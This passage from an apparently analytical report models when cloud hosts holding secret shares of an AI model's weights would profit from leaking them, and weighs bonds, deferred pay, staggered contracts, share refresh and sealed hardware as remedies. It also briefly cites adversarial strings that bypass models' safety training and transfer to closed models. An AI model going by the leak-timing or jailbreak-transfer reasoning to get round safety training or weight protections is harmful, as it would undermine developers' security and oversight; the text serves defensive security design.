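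*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the price of a token halves every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, or falls by about 15% and 11% a quarter. It finds no clear trend for flagship models, partly because models that reason at length before answering cost far more. These figures are only a rough guide to how fast the rent falls. They are prices for a class of models, whose members change as new ones come out, so the price of a single ageing model may well fall faster. They also measure revenue, of which the rent is only a small part.

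Customers keep paying for closed models even when free ones are nearly as good. Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation figure that closed providers received 96% of model revenue from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. By August 2026, eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models were open-weight, so the 96% figure may be out of date.

If these figures are roughly right, the price most commercial buyers would pay for leaked weights falls faster than the rent the hosts earn, and the risk of a leak is highest just after the hosts receive a new model. This doesn't hold if the developer stops using the model.

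### When the developer retires the model

Some models are retired much sooner after release than others. In January 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Opus from its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models), 22 months after the model's release. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after its release. Both companies gave at least three months' notice.

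If hosting income ends when the model is retired, the hosts then have nothing to lose by selling the weights, which may still be worth something. If the weights' price starts at $300 million and falls 20% each quarter, two hosts could sell them for about $58 million after retirement at 22 months, or about $215 million after retirement at four and a half months. Early retirement is therefore much more dangerous, and a developer may not be able to plan for it. If the developer withdraws a model because testers have found a dangerous capability, that discovery could also raise the price some buyers would pay.

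The risk of sudden retirement also affects what hosts do beforehand. In the earlier example, the contract has a 25% chance of ending each year, and the hosts can still sell their shares afterwards. If the leak price stays constant, waiting for the contract to end is worth $106 million and leaking at once is worth $55 million. If the leak price falls by 20% a quarter, waiting is worth $29 million, so the host leaks at once. The host switches from waiting to leaking when the decline reaches about 8% a quarter.

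A host that expects to receive the developer's next model loses little income when the old one is retired, but would lose the rent on the new one if a leak of the old model were traced to it. Obsolescence then helps the developer, because the leak price falls as the old model ages while the hosts still stand to lose the new model's rent.

### Cheaper ways to acquire the capability

The falling leak price is one case of a general process that Sytsma (2026) models in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. Each actor in the framework compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once a developer has demonstrated the capability, that cost tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, so a regime trying to restrict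 access has more of them to watch. Controls on chips or cloud access raise the cost, but Sytsma concludes that they delay the spread for a limited period and may not contain the capability permanently.

The same falling cost limits what a buyer would pay for stolen weights. Suppose building an equivalent model would cost the buyer $2 billion today, and that cost halves each year. After about 18 months, building one would cost less than the $696 million that two hosts in the running example would demand, if the rent hasn't fallen by then.

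Distillation is one cheap way to acquire a capability. Protecting the weights doesn't prevent it, as the American think tank CNAS (2026) notes, because it doesn't require access to them. A developer that blocks distillation protects its lead but also removes a substitute for leaked weights, which raises the price a buyer would pay for them. Export controls also raise that price for a buyer that has enough chips to run a model but can't get enough to train one.

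Sytsma recommends using the time gained through controls to develop safeguards on the other inputs that turn a capability into harm. These safeguards avoid the side effect because, if a buyer can't obtain the materials for a weapon, the model's advice on making it is worth less, whether the buyer trained the model or bought it from the hosts.

### What keeps its value

Some uses of a model don't depend on its being the best, so a model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous even if a newer one is better at it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was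 six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

The harm from a leak can therefore last much longer than the leak price. A dangerous capability keeps its price only while no free model offers it. Nobody has to pay hosts for what GLM-5.3 can do, because anyone can download it. Free models may take a little longer to catch up in cyber work than in general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, the previous version, still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. If open developers withheld a capability, such as help with biological weapons, it could keep its price for years.

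Defenders can also reduce the value of stolen weights by fixing the software flaws that a thief could use them to exploit. After Anthropic let partner organisations use its Mythos Preview model to find and fix such flaws, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. A thief with the same model can't exploit flaws that users have patched, though many systems go unpatched for years.

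Old weights can also help an attacker study a newer model. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues searched for strings of text that bypassed open models' safety training. The same strings often worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen, though far less often on Anthropic's Claude. A predecessor's weights should help an attacker more than those of an unrelated open model, especially if the developer built the successor from the same base. They stay useful for this purpose until the developer changes its methods, and no open-weight release can substitute for them.

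If the weights keep even a small lasting value, selling them eventually becomes profitable for the hosts. For example, the leak price might fall quickly at first but never go below $30 million, because some buyer will always pay that much. However slowly the rent declines, the hosts' expected loss eventually falls below $30 million. If the rent falls by 10% a quarter, this happens after about four years, and from then on two hosts gain by selling the model.

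## Which contract terms and share-handling rules keep hosts honest at the end?

Once the last payment has arrived, a host has no hosting income left to lose, and its share may still be worth selling. The developer then needs either to put something else of the host's at risk or to make the share useless. In the running example, each leaking host gains $150 million and the developer traces half of all leaks. Each host therefore needs $300 million at risk in its last quarter, which is 15 quarters of rent. (Formulas and dollar figures without a named author are again new derivations, and the leak price stays at $300 million unless stated otherwise.)

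### Bonds

The most direct remedy is a bond. Each host deposits $300 million when it signs the contract, forfeits the money if the developer traces a leak to it, and otherwise gets it back with interest. Unlike a fine, a bond can be collected even if the host goes bankrupt, because the host has paid it in advance.

A bond of this size deters a leak in every quarter even if the host expects no future income, so the developer could stop paying rent. The developer would still have to compensate hosts for tying up their money. If the deposit earns 4% a year and the host's cost of capital is 12%, the bond costs the host $24 million a year, less than a third of the $80 million it now earns in rent. A host that borrows at Oracle's 7.24% would need about $10 million a year, and one that borrows at CoreWeave's 16.7% would need about $38 million.

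Bonds seem much cheaper than rents, yet they aren't more common, which suggests that they carry other costs. The economist Kevin Lang argues that bonds must be costly in employment too, because employers watch for shirking, which they would never need to do if workers could post bonds at no cost. For hosts, the costs include the risk of losing the money through a mistake and the difficulty of raising it. *Cryptographic and Financial Fairness* (Friolo, Massacci and colleagues, 2022) studies deposits that parties to a secure multiparty computation forfeit if they quit early. In its experiments, locking up a deposit cost a party up to 0.49%, and some designs were practical only for parties with far more money than the sum at stake. A hosting bond stays locked for years, so it costs much more and also favours large cloud companies. That may suit a developer worried about small hosts with little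 to lose, but it leaves fewer hosts to choose from when capacity is scarce.

*When One Leak Pays Forever* gives a rule for the smallest equal bond. Let λ_m be the most that a group of m hosts can earn from a leak. With the chance of attribution included, each host's bond must be at least the largest value of

λ_m/(q·m) for every group size m from k to n

If every group gets the same $300 million, deterring two hosts takes bonds of $300 million each and deterring three takes only $200 million each, so each bond must be large enough to deter a pair. But a larger group may be able to charge more. If a buyer would pay $500 million for all three hosts to join in, because no host would be left to arrange a second sale, each bond has to be $333 million.

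The bond may have to be even higher. Lin and colleagues note that a group can leak through the smallest subset that can do so and share the money with the rest. If two hosts supply the shares and pay the third to stay silent, only those two may be traceable, and each would need a bond of $500 million.

The bonds can differ in size. Lin and colleagues show that the cheapest set of bonds solves a linear program (a standard type of optimisation problem) with one constraint for each group able to leak. In the running example, the bonds of every pair must add up to at least $600 million. If one host can raise only $200 million, the other two must deposit $400 million each, and the total rises from $900 million to $1 billion.

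The program minimises the total deposit, but a developer that compensates its hosts cares about the cost of the deposits. With two hosts at Oracle's borrowing rate and one at CoreWeave's, equal bonds cost about $58 million a year. Taking $600 million from each of the two cheaper borrowers and nothing from the third host would cost $39 million a year. The third host would then have nothing at stake, but any partner would expect to lose the full $300 million price.

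### Deferred pay

A host without $300 million in cash could build up a bond from its rent. The developer would pay the rent into an account and release it only some time after the contract ended. In the earlier example, rent was $20 million of the host's $263 million in quarterly revenue, so the host could still pay for its chips and electricity without it.

Edward Lazear proposed a similar explanation for how companies pay their staff in papers from 1979 and 1981. As Lang summarises it, workers accept low wages at first and receive higher wages later, but lose their jobs and the later wages if they are caught shirking, so the low early wages serve as a bond. *A Test of Lazear's Theory of Delayed Payment Contracts* (Hutchens, 1987) examines the theory's prediction that such contracts should be rarer in jobs where effort is easy to monitor. On this reasoning, hosting is a good candidate for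 deferred pay because a host can copy its share without anyone noticing.

The table shows what each host would lose if the developer traced a leak to it in the first or last quarter of the contract. It assumes that withheld rent earns 12% a year, the same as the host's discount rate. Each figure must be at least $300 million.

| Contract | Rent paid quarterly: first quarter | Rent paid quarterly: last quarter | Rent withheld: first quarter | Rent withheld: last quarter |
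|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $125 million | $0 | $145 million | $177 million |
| 5 years | $290 million | $0 | $310 million | $531 million |
| 10 years | $465 million | $0 | $485 million | $1,466 million |

When the developer withholds the rent, the host could lose the whole value of the contract at any time from the first day to the last. At $20 million a quarter, a five-year contract is just long enough to keep the host honest, while a two-year contract would need a rent of about $41 million a quarter. In a ten-year contract, the developer could pay the rent normally for the first five years and withhold it for the last five.

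Starting to withhold rent later wouldn't work. Thirteen quarters of withheld rent would grow to more than $300 million by the end, but the host would have only $221 million at risk when the withholding began, so it would leak then. An up-front bond avoids this early shortfall.

If the withheld rent earned no interest, the $400 million that a host in a five-year contract was waiting for would be worth only $233 million to it at the start. The contract would then be unsafe for its first nine quarters.

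In Lazear's model, the employer can pay out the remaining money on a worker's last day because a retired worker can no longer shirk. A host can still sell a copy of its share after the contract ends, so its money has to stay locked up for longer.

### Who holds the money?

If the developer holds the host's deposit, it can gain $300 million by falsely accusing the host of leaking. The developer might also go bankrupt, and a host that expects this has less reason to protect its deposit. A host that holds its own deposit can spend it. It is safer to have an independent bank hold the deposit and an arbitrator decide whether the host leaked.

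The rules for dividing a forfeited bond also affect false accusations. In *Cryptoeconomic Security for Data Availability Committees*, Tas and Boneh (2022) design penalties for groups of computers that store data for a blockchain. Each member deposits a stake with a program that runs on the blockchain. If a client asks for data and too few members answer, the program takes the stakes of those that didn't, gives the client part of the money and destroys the rest. The client's part is more than a complaint costs but less than one member's stake.

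A hosting contract could similarly pay the developer enough to cover its investigation and send the rest to someone neither side controls. The developer would then gain little from a false accusation, except a way out of a contract it no longer wanted.

Tas and Boneh also keep the penalty small when a member fails to answer but the client gets its data from other members, since the failure may be a harmless fault. A developer could similarly charge a modest amount for missing access logs and reserve the full $300 million penalty for a proven leak.

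Their program has an easier job than an arbitrator would, because a client can make its request on the blockchain, where everyone sees who answers. The sale of a copied share leaves no such public record. The arbitrator would have to rely on imperfect tracing and might punish an honest host. If a fraction f of honest hosts wrongly lose their bonds, the bond F deters a leak only if

(q − f)F ≥ L

With f at 5%, the bond has to rise from $300 million to $333 million, and an honest host expects to lose about $17 million of it. Developers would have to pay hosts at least that much extra to sign. A lower standard of proof raises both q and f, so it helps only if it raises q by more than f, and even then honest hosts cost more to hire.

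### Partial penalties and slow release

One way to protect honest hosts from mistakes is to take only part of the bond for each offence. Shang and colleagues show how this can fail when cheating is repeated. In their model, secretly using a cheaper language model saves a company Δ per round. An audit catches it with probability c and takes a fraction α of its remaining deposit S. Looking at one round alone, cheating seems unprofitable if

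cαS ≥ Δ

But each penalty shrinks the deposit and therefore the next penalty, while the saving from cheating stays the same. A company that cheats in every round can come out ahead even though its first act of cheating seems unprofitable. To deter constant cheating, the expected first penalty cαS must be at least

Δ(1 + δcα/(1 − δ))

With a 1% chance of an audit, a 20% penalty and a δ of 0.95, the deposit has to be about 4% larger than in the one-round calculation. With the corrected daily δ of 0.985 to 0.995, it has to be 13% to 40% larger. The required deposit grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

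A host can sell a given model only once, so its bond can't be used up by thousands of small thefts. But the bond can still shrink with each traced leak if the host receives one model after another. Suppose a host deposits $600 million and forfeits half of what remains whenever the developer traces a leak. The expected penalty for the first leak is $150 million, which equals the gain. If the developer traced that leak but kept the host on, the expected penalty for leaking the next model would be only $75 million. The host would therefore profit from leaking both.

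Taking the entire deposit solves this. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, it left cheaters 84% to 87% worse off than honest companies, whichever cheating strategy they used. They still prefer partial penalties because audits of language models are noisy. Two machines running the same model correctly can give different answers because of rounding, and a company could lose its whole deposit to a single false alarm. A developer makes far fewer accusations and can investigate each one at length, so taking the full deposit and dismissing the host works better for hosting. If the developer keeps a penalised host, it should require a full new deposit before sending another share.

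Shang and colleagues also raise the audit rate and the penalty for companies with suspicious records, but this would do little against a host that behaves perfectly until its last quarter. A third part of their design, the slow release of deposits, is more useful for hosting. When a company asks to leave, its deposit stays at risk for a fixed period, 200 days in their suggested settings, and the amount at risk falls steadily to zero. In one simulation, a company that kept cheating during this period earned 6.7% more than an honest one, compared with 10% to 14% more in systems that returned deposits without delay. Those systems also lacked the other safeguards, so slow release explains only part of the difference.

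For hosts, the bond should fall no faster than the leak price. Suppose the contract ends when the weights are worth $300 million to a buyer, and this price then falls by 20% a quarter. The table compares the bond each host needs with a steady release over two years:

| Quarters after the contract ends | Bond needed | Bond left under steady release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300 million | $300 million |
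| 2 | $192 million | $225 million |
| 4 | $123 million | $150 million |
| 6 | $79 million | $75 million |
| 8 | $50 million | $0 |

Releasing the bond at a steady rate is slow enough for a little over a year and then too fast. Slow investigations make this worse, because a host that leaks on the last day loses only what remains of its bond when the leak is traced. If tracing takes a year, the developer would have to hold the full $300 million for a year before releasing any of it.

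If some buyer will always pay $30 million for the weights, each host must leave $30 million on deposit indefinitely. Hosts are unlikely to agree to that, so a developer that uses bonds probably has to accept that its old models will eventually be for sale.

### Renewal and successor models

The developer could also keep a five-year contract from seeming close to its end by extending it every quarter, so that the hosts always have 20 more quarters of rent ahead. The hosts would stay honest while the extensions continued, but once the developer stopped, they would hold an ordinary five-year contract with a last quarter.

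Combining these extensions with deferred pay would close that gap. The developer would pay rent normally while it kept extending the contract, then pay it into a locked account once it decided to stop. The drawback is that a developer that no longer wanted secret-shared hosting would still owe its three hosts five years of rent, worth about $900 million in present value.

A contract for the developer's next model can also protect the old one. This principle comes from research on price-fixing. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) examines when firms that compete in several markets find it easier to collude. If cheating in one market brings punishment in all of them, a firm compares its total gain from cheating with its total loss. Firms with more than enough to lose in one market can then also collude in another, where the potential loss alone wouldn't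 deter cheating.

Suppose a host is in the last quarter of its contract for an old model and has an open-ended contract for a new one. Leaking each model would earn it $150 million. If the contracts are separate, it expects to lose nothing by leaking the old model and $348 million by leaking the new one, so it leaks only the old one. If a traced leak of either model ends both contracts, a host that leaks one might as well leak both. That would earn it $300 million, but it would still expect to lose $348 million, so it stays honest.

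Linking the contracts costs the developer nothing extra if it was going to hire the host anyway, but linking helps only if one of the contracts deters leaking more strongly than it needs to. With two old models and one new one, all at full price, the host would gain $450 million by leaking them, and it would do so. But if an old model's price has fallen by 20% a quarter for two years, leaking it adds only $25 million to the host's gain.

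Hosts also need to be able to trust the promise of future work, since the developer could later choose a cheaper host or switch to trusted hardware. The developer should sign the successor contract well before the old one ends. It could also promise each host $300 million in deferred pay if the developer doesn't renew, paid out gradually as long as no leak comes to light. The developer would bear the full cost of these payments if it left.

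Even if hosts have good reason to expect successor models, one model will eventually be the last. Unless the hosts have money on deposit by then, they can leak that model when the payments stop.

### Staggered end dates

A leak needs two hosts, so the developer can stagger the end dates of their contracts. Suppose host A is in its last quarter and host B has an open-ended contract. A expects to lose nothing from a leak, and B expects to lose $348 million. Their joint loss exceeds the $300 million price, so no split of the money would satisfy both.

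This costs the developer nothing beyond the rents it already pays, but the margin is thin. The result depends on B's contract, as the table shows:

| Host B's contract | B's expected loss | Does it cover the $300 million price? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, never ends early | $348 million | Yes |
| Open-ended, 10% chance a year of ending | $178 million | No |
| 40 quarters left | $236 million | No |
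| 20 quarters left | $151 million | No |

The protection fails if B's contract has more than a 1.8% chance of ending each year. A fixed contract would need 70 quarters left, or more than 17 years. With 20 quarters left, B's rent would have to be about $40 million a quarter, twice the current level. A no longer contributes to the deterrent, so B has to provide all of it, and a bond from either host would help.

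Even under good conditions, the protection lasts only as long as B's contract. When B's payments also stop, neither host has any hosting income to lose, and A may still have its share. Staggering the end dates gives the developer time to make A's share worthless, which it has to do before B's contract ends.

### Replacing the shares

Share refresh is the standard way to make old shares worthless. It changes every share without changing the secret or requiring anyone to rebuild it. Amir Herzberg and colleagues described the method in 1995 for secrets that have to survive repeated break-ins.

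In the earlier example, the weight is 37 and the shares of hosts 1, 2 and 3 are 81, 24 and 68, which are points on the line 37 + 44x, wrapping at 101. A refresh has four steps:

1. Each host picks a random line that starts at zero. Suppose their slopes are 10, 25 and 30.
2. Each host sends every other host the value of its line at that host's position. Host 1, for example, sends 20 to host 2 and 30 to host 3.
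3. Each host adds the values it received, and its own, to its old share. The slopes sum to 65, so the new shares are 81 + 65 = 146, 24 + 130 = 154 and 68 + 195 = 263, which wrap to 45, 53 and 61.
4. Every host deletes its old share and the values it received.

The new shares lie on the line 37 + 8x, so hosts 1 and 2 can still recover the weight as 2 × 45 − 53 = 37. But if somebody combines host 1's old share with host 2's new one, the result is 2 × 81 − 53 = 109, which wraps to 8 and reveals nothing about the weight. (The full method also includes checks that catch a host sending inconsistent values.)

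The developer has the complete weights, so it could issue new shares itself. At eight bytes per weight, each host's shares of a trillion-weight model take up eight terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could deliver in about two hours. A refresh therefore uses few resources compared with running the model on shares.

Refresh works well against a thief who breaks into host 1 this year and host 2 next year. It also stops a former host that kept its share from recovering the weights with a current host that deleted its old one. But if hosts 1 and 2 both kept their old shares from the same period, they can still combine 81 and 24 to get 37, however many times the developer has refreshed since. With a threshold of k of n, at least n − k + 1 hosts must delete their old shares after each refresh, or two of the three in this example.

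A profit-seeking host has good reason to keep a copy of its share, because storage costs almost nothing and the copy is valuable if just one other host has kept one too. Even if the developer returns bonds only after an inspection, the inspectors may miss a hidden copy. Refreshing the shares therefore protects against hosts that honestly deleted their old shares and were tempted later, but it does little against hosts that planned all along to keep a copy.

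#### Hardware that prevents copying

If a host can't copy its share, the developer doesn't have to trust the host to delete it. The share would sit inside a sealed module that does the host's part of the computation but never outputs the share. Lin and colleagues warn that this alone isn't enough, at least for decryption keys, because holders can give the modules themselves to a buyer. In their design, a module works only for the current period, and the system revokes and replaces it once a leak becomes public.

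If the shares of the weights were kept in such modules, a buyer with two modules could run the model without ever seeing the weights. If the modules also needed the developer's permission every week, they would stop working soon after the developer noticed they were missing. For a buyer that gains $8.4 million a quarter from the model, a week's use is worth about $650,000, compared with $300 million for permanent possession, so the hosts would have little to sell even in their last quarter.

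This is the only remedy here that removes the prize instead of adding a penalty, but it makes the developer depend on the module's manufacturer. The earlier analysis of data-centre companies assumed that anyone with physical access to a machine can extract its secrets, and hosts would have years to try. If the modules were completely reliable, the developer could also put the whole model in one of them and avoid the overhead of secret sharing. Combining modules with secret sharing makes sense if the modules are good but imperfect, because thieves would have to break into modules at two companies.

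### Do long relationships also help colluders?

Most of these remedies keep the same hosts working for the developer longer, which also gives the hosts more time to build trust with each other and with a regular buyer.

Tas and Boneh formalize this concern. In their model, an adversary bribes committee members to withhold data, and members who do so lose their stakes. If members care only about average earnings, the chance that a request fails is at most the briber's budget divided by the combined stakes of the members who must be silenced, less a small adjustment for the cost of answering. With 300,000 members who each deposit 32 ether, then worth about $39,000, a $3.9 million bribe could buy only a 0.1% chance of failure, and certain failure would cost about 1,000 times as much.

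The briber's payment and the bribed member's withholding don't happen at the same moment, so either side could break its promise. A trusted go-between would solve this problem, but Tas and Boneh prove that participants who value the future enough can sustain the bribery in every round without one. Before each request, a shared random draw decides whether the bribed members should withhold the data. If a member answers anyway, the briber never pays it again. If the briber fails to offer enough, the members stop cooperating. Valuing future income, which gives hosts a reason to protect their contracts, can therefore also help them keep an illegal bargain.

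But repetition doesn't make bribery any cheaper. The highest failure rate the parties can sustain is the same as in a single round, so a stake large enough to deter a bribe from a trusted partner still works. Repetition does remove the extra safety that comes from colluders' distrust, but a developer shouldn't rely on that anyway.

The result also implies that a buyer with too little money to buy the weights outright could buy a chance of receiving them. Suppose two hosts have bonds of $300 million each. A buyer with only $30 million could offer it for a 10% chance of receiving the weights. The hosts would break even, because their expected loss is also $30 million. The buyer would make this offer only if they valued the weights at $300 million or more, so the bonds still deter anyone who values the weights less.

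Selling one model is a one-shot game, since the buyer needs nothing more from the hosts once it has the weights. With a series of models, a buyer that cheats the hosts on one loses access to the next. Bernheim and Whinston's reasoning suggests that hosts that compete in several markets can also punish each other in all of them. But Tas and Boneh assume that members stay on the committee after losing a stake, whereas a developer can dismiss any host it catches leaking. If the developer traces half of all leaks, a host that leaks every model will be dismissed after two leaks on average.

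A developer that has to choose between keeping its hosts for a long time and replacing them often is better off keeping them. Frequent replacement could stop hosts from building trust in each other, but hosts without that trust can still collude through a go-between, and each replacement leaves another company with an old share and no contract to lose.
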